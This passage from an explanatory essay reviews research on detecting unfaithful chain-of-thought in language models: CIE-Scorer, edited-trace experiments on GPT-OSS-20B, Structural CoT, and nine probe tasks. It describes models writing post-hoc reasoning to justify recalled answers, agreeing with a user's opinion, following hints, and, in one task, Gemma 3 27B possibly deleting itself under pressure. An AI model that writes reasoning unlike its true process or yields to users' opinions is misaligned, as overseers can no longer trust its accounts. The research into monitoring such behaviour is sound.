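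A good score therefore shows only that a method agrees with the experts' labels. If CIE-Scorer correctly detected that a model had worked backwards, but the experts had seen nothing wrong, the benchmark would count this as a false alarm. It is unsurprising that language models do well as judges, since they and the experts look for the same kinds of signs in the same text. The benchmark paper raises the hope of using circuit analysis to test whether those signs match the model's actual process. CIE-Scorer can't provide that test because it was trained on the experts' labels.

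The labels also correlate with correctness. The experts called 52% of the traces with wrong answers unfaithful, but only 23% of those with right answers. A rule that called every wrong answer unfaithful would reach 68% accuracy and an F1 of 52 across the benchmark, better than most published scores for methods that edit the trace or track token probabilities. A detector could therefore score fairly well just by picking out mistakes. But the correlation is far from perfect, since 189 wrong traces were labelled faithful and 185 correct ones unfaithful.

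Shen and colleagues offer some evidence that CIE-Scorer's distance can help identify the kind of problem in a trace. Post-hoc reasoning correlated mainly with differences between the nodes of the two graphs (0.58, compared with 0.22 for the edges), while spurious chains correlated mainly with differences between the edges (0.61, compared with 0.24 for the nodes). But these are correlations with the experts' labels, and an auditor who knows only that a trace has a large distance doesn't know where the 5 came from. To find out, the auditor would have to examine the circuit for that sentence, identify a source such as the user's suggestion, and confirm it by intervening.

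### When the test changes the mechanism

In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues at Brown University (2026) demonstrate that intervening has its own problem. They gave OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B sums such as 111 + 435, with the reasoning already written in a standard form: "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546". They then changed the second 511 to 611 and checked whether the model wrote 641 next, as it should if it was using that number. The model followed the change in only 21.1% of 256 sums.

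When the researchers changed both copies of the number, the model followed the change every time, even though the text now contained the false statement "111 + 400 = 611". It seems to have relied on the written number when the two copies agreed, and on other information when they didn't.

To test this, the researchers recorded the model's attention patterns on 20 other sums with no edits and imposed them on the edited traces. The model then followed the changed number 73.3% of the time. It did so only 14.7% of the time when the imposed patterns came from other edited traces, so freezing attention can't by itself explain the increase. The model evidently shifts its attention away from a number that doesn't fit. Changes to activations in the middle layers also had more effect than changes to the text, perhaps because the model had already checked the number in earlier layers.

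A model that still answers 5 after an edit changes the middle line to "2x = 12" may therefore have used that line in the original run, in which case the test would be correct only about the edited run. Unlike the backup components in the hydra effect, this switch bypasses the written step, so the edit changes whether the text is faithful.

Kang and colleagues also let the model continue freely after an edit and read 60 of the results. In 44, the model explicitly corrected the error, and in two it carried the error into the final answer. In the other 14, it reached the right answer without mentioning the error, either stating the answer anyway or adding a step that cancelled the error. After an edit to the sum 252 + 175, for example, it wrote "252 + 500 - 325".

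These sums are easy enough that the model may not need to write out any steps. Most of the other steps showed the attention effect less clearly. Freezing attention is also an intervention that puts the model in a state it would not reach by itself. It was practical here only because the traces were identical apart from the numbers, which is never true of ordinary reasoning.

### Traces with a known history

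Researchers can avoid the problem by leaving the trace unedited. This is an advantage of CIE-Scorer and CRV, which use attribution graphs of unedited runs, but interventions are still needed to confirm what a graph seems to show. Researchers can also change the question and the middle line together, so that the model has no inconsistency to correct. But the model should then give the same answer whether it calculates or recalls it, so the test can't distinguish the two.

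A more promising approach starts with a mechanism that researchers already know. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues, 2026) trains models to write a graph of operations instead of ordinary sentences. A program then runs the graph to get the answer, so researchers know exactly how the answer follows from the graph. For 2x + 3 = 13, the graph might subtract 3 from 13 and divide the result by 2.

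It can still be unclear why the model wrote that graph. It could have recalled the 5 and then written a graph that produces it, much as Haiku found a cosine that would produce the user's answer. Senatorov and colleagues report that their models tend to derive answers from the graphs rather than write the graphs afterwards to justify the answers. But the training also rewards graphs that overlap with a reference solution, which could teach a model to write familiar-looking steps.

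Researchers could also test detectors on traces whose mechanism is known. They could remove the question after the model writes "2x = 10" and recompute the activations, so that the 5 has to come from that line. For comparison, they could fix the answer first and have the model write steps that lead to it. A good detector should tell the two kinds of trace apart even when the wording is the same, without relying on an irrelevant clue such as the missing question. It might still fail on ordinary traces in which the model calculates and recalls at once, but researchers would at least know which of its classifications of the test traces were right.

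### Nine tasks with checkable answers

In a 2026 post, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues released nine tasks whose labels don't depend on how a trace looks to a reader. They got most of the labels by resampling. For example, a partial trace is labelled as about to end if the model stops reasoning shortly afterwards in at least 45 of 50 continuations.

They compared three kinds of probe with GPT-5.2, which read the text, sometimes with a few labelled examples. They also tried TF-IDF, a simple method that classifies a text by how often it uses particular words. In a harder test, they applied each method to a different kind of question from the one that supplied its training or tuning data. The table gives the results of that test, except for the last task, where the methods only had to select sentences.

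| What the method has to work out | Result |
|---|---|
| Will the model stop reasoning within 100 tokens? | Probes did very well; GPT-5.2 did worse than chance |
| Will Gemma 3 27B, told repeatedly that it is wrong, use a command to delete itself? | Two of the three kinds of probe did best |
| Will this reasoning make the model report more or less confidence later? | All methods were near chance or worse |
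| Did the model agree because the user stated an opinion? | Probes and GPT-5.2 fell to about chance; TF-IDF held up best |
| Did the model follow a professor's hint? | A probe that uses the whole trace did best |
| Is this an answer the model rarely gives? | Most methods were barely above chance |
| Is this trace unusually long or short for the question? | GPT-5.2 did well, and one probe matched it |
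| How undecided is the model at this point? | All methods typically did worse than guessing the average |
| Which few early sentences preserve the model's answer? | No method did particularly well |

The probes or TF-IDF beat GPT-5.2 on six of the nine tasks. This is limited support for looking inside the model, because TF-IDF uses only the text. On the seven main tasks, TF-IDF was one of two methods that scored significantly above chance on average in the harder test. Part of the advantage over GPT-5.2 therefore comes from training on many labelled examples, which GPT-5.2 didn't have. GPT-5.2 also had a strong bias on the first task, predicting that the model was about to stop in at least 93% of the harder cases, when the true figure was 50%.

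The professor's hint task comes closest to testing faithfulness. Its score is the share of hint-following traces that a method identifies multiplied by the share of independent traces it identifies, so guessing gives 0.25. On familiar kinds of question, GPT-5.2 scored 0.77 and the best probe 0.66. On questions about everyday physical tasks, GPT-5.2 fell to 0.46 without examples, while the probe that uses the whole trace scored 0.67. Activations may therefore contain signs of hint-following that transfer better than the signs in the text, although the harder test had only 20 questions.

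In this task, the hint always points to the right answer. When Ivanova and colleagues allowed wrong hints, GPT-5.2 could reach an AUROC above 96 out of 100, often just by checking whether the model had got the question wrong. The task about the user's opinion has a similar shortcut. Models are more easily swayed when they are unsure, so a method that measured only the model's uncertainty, with an AUROC of 83, could identify many of the swayed answers without detecting any influence from the user.

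The labels are also more reliable for a question than for a single trace. Suppose a model answers B 30% of the time without a hint and 60% of the time with one. About half of the traces that end in B would probably have done so without the hint, but they look the same as the ones the hint changed. The researchers adjust their scores for this. None of the methods they tested traces circuits, but the hint task would be a fairer test of CIE-Scorer than FaithCoT-Bench is, because the hint task's labels come from what the model does when the hint is removed.
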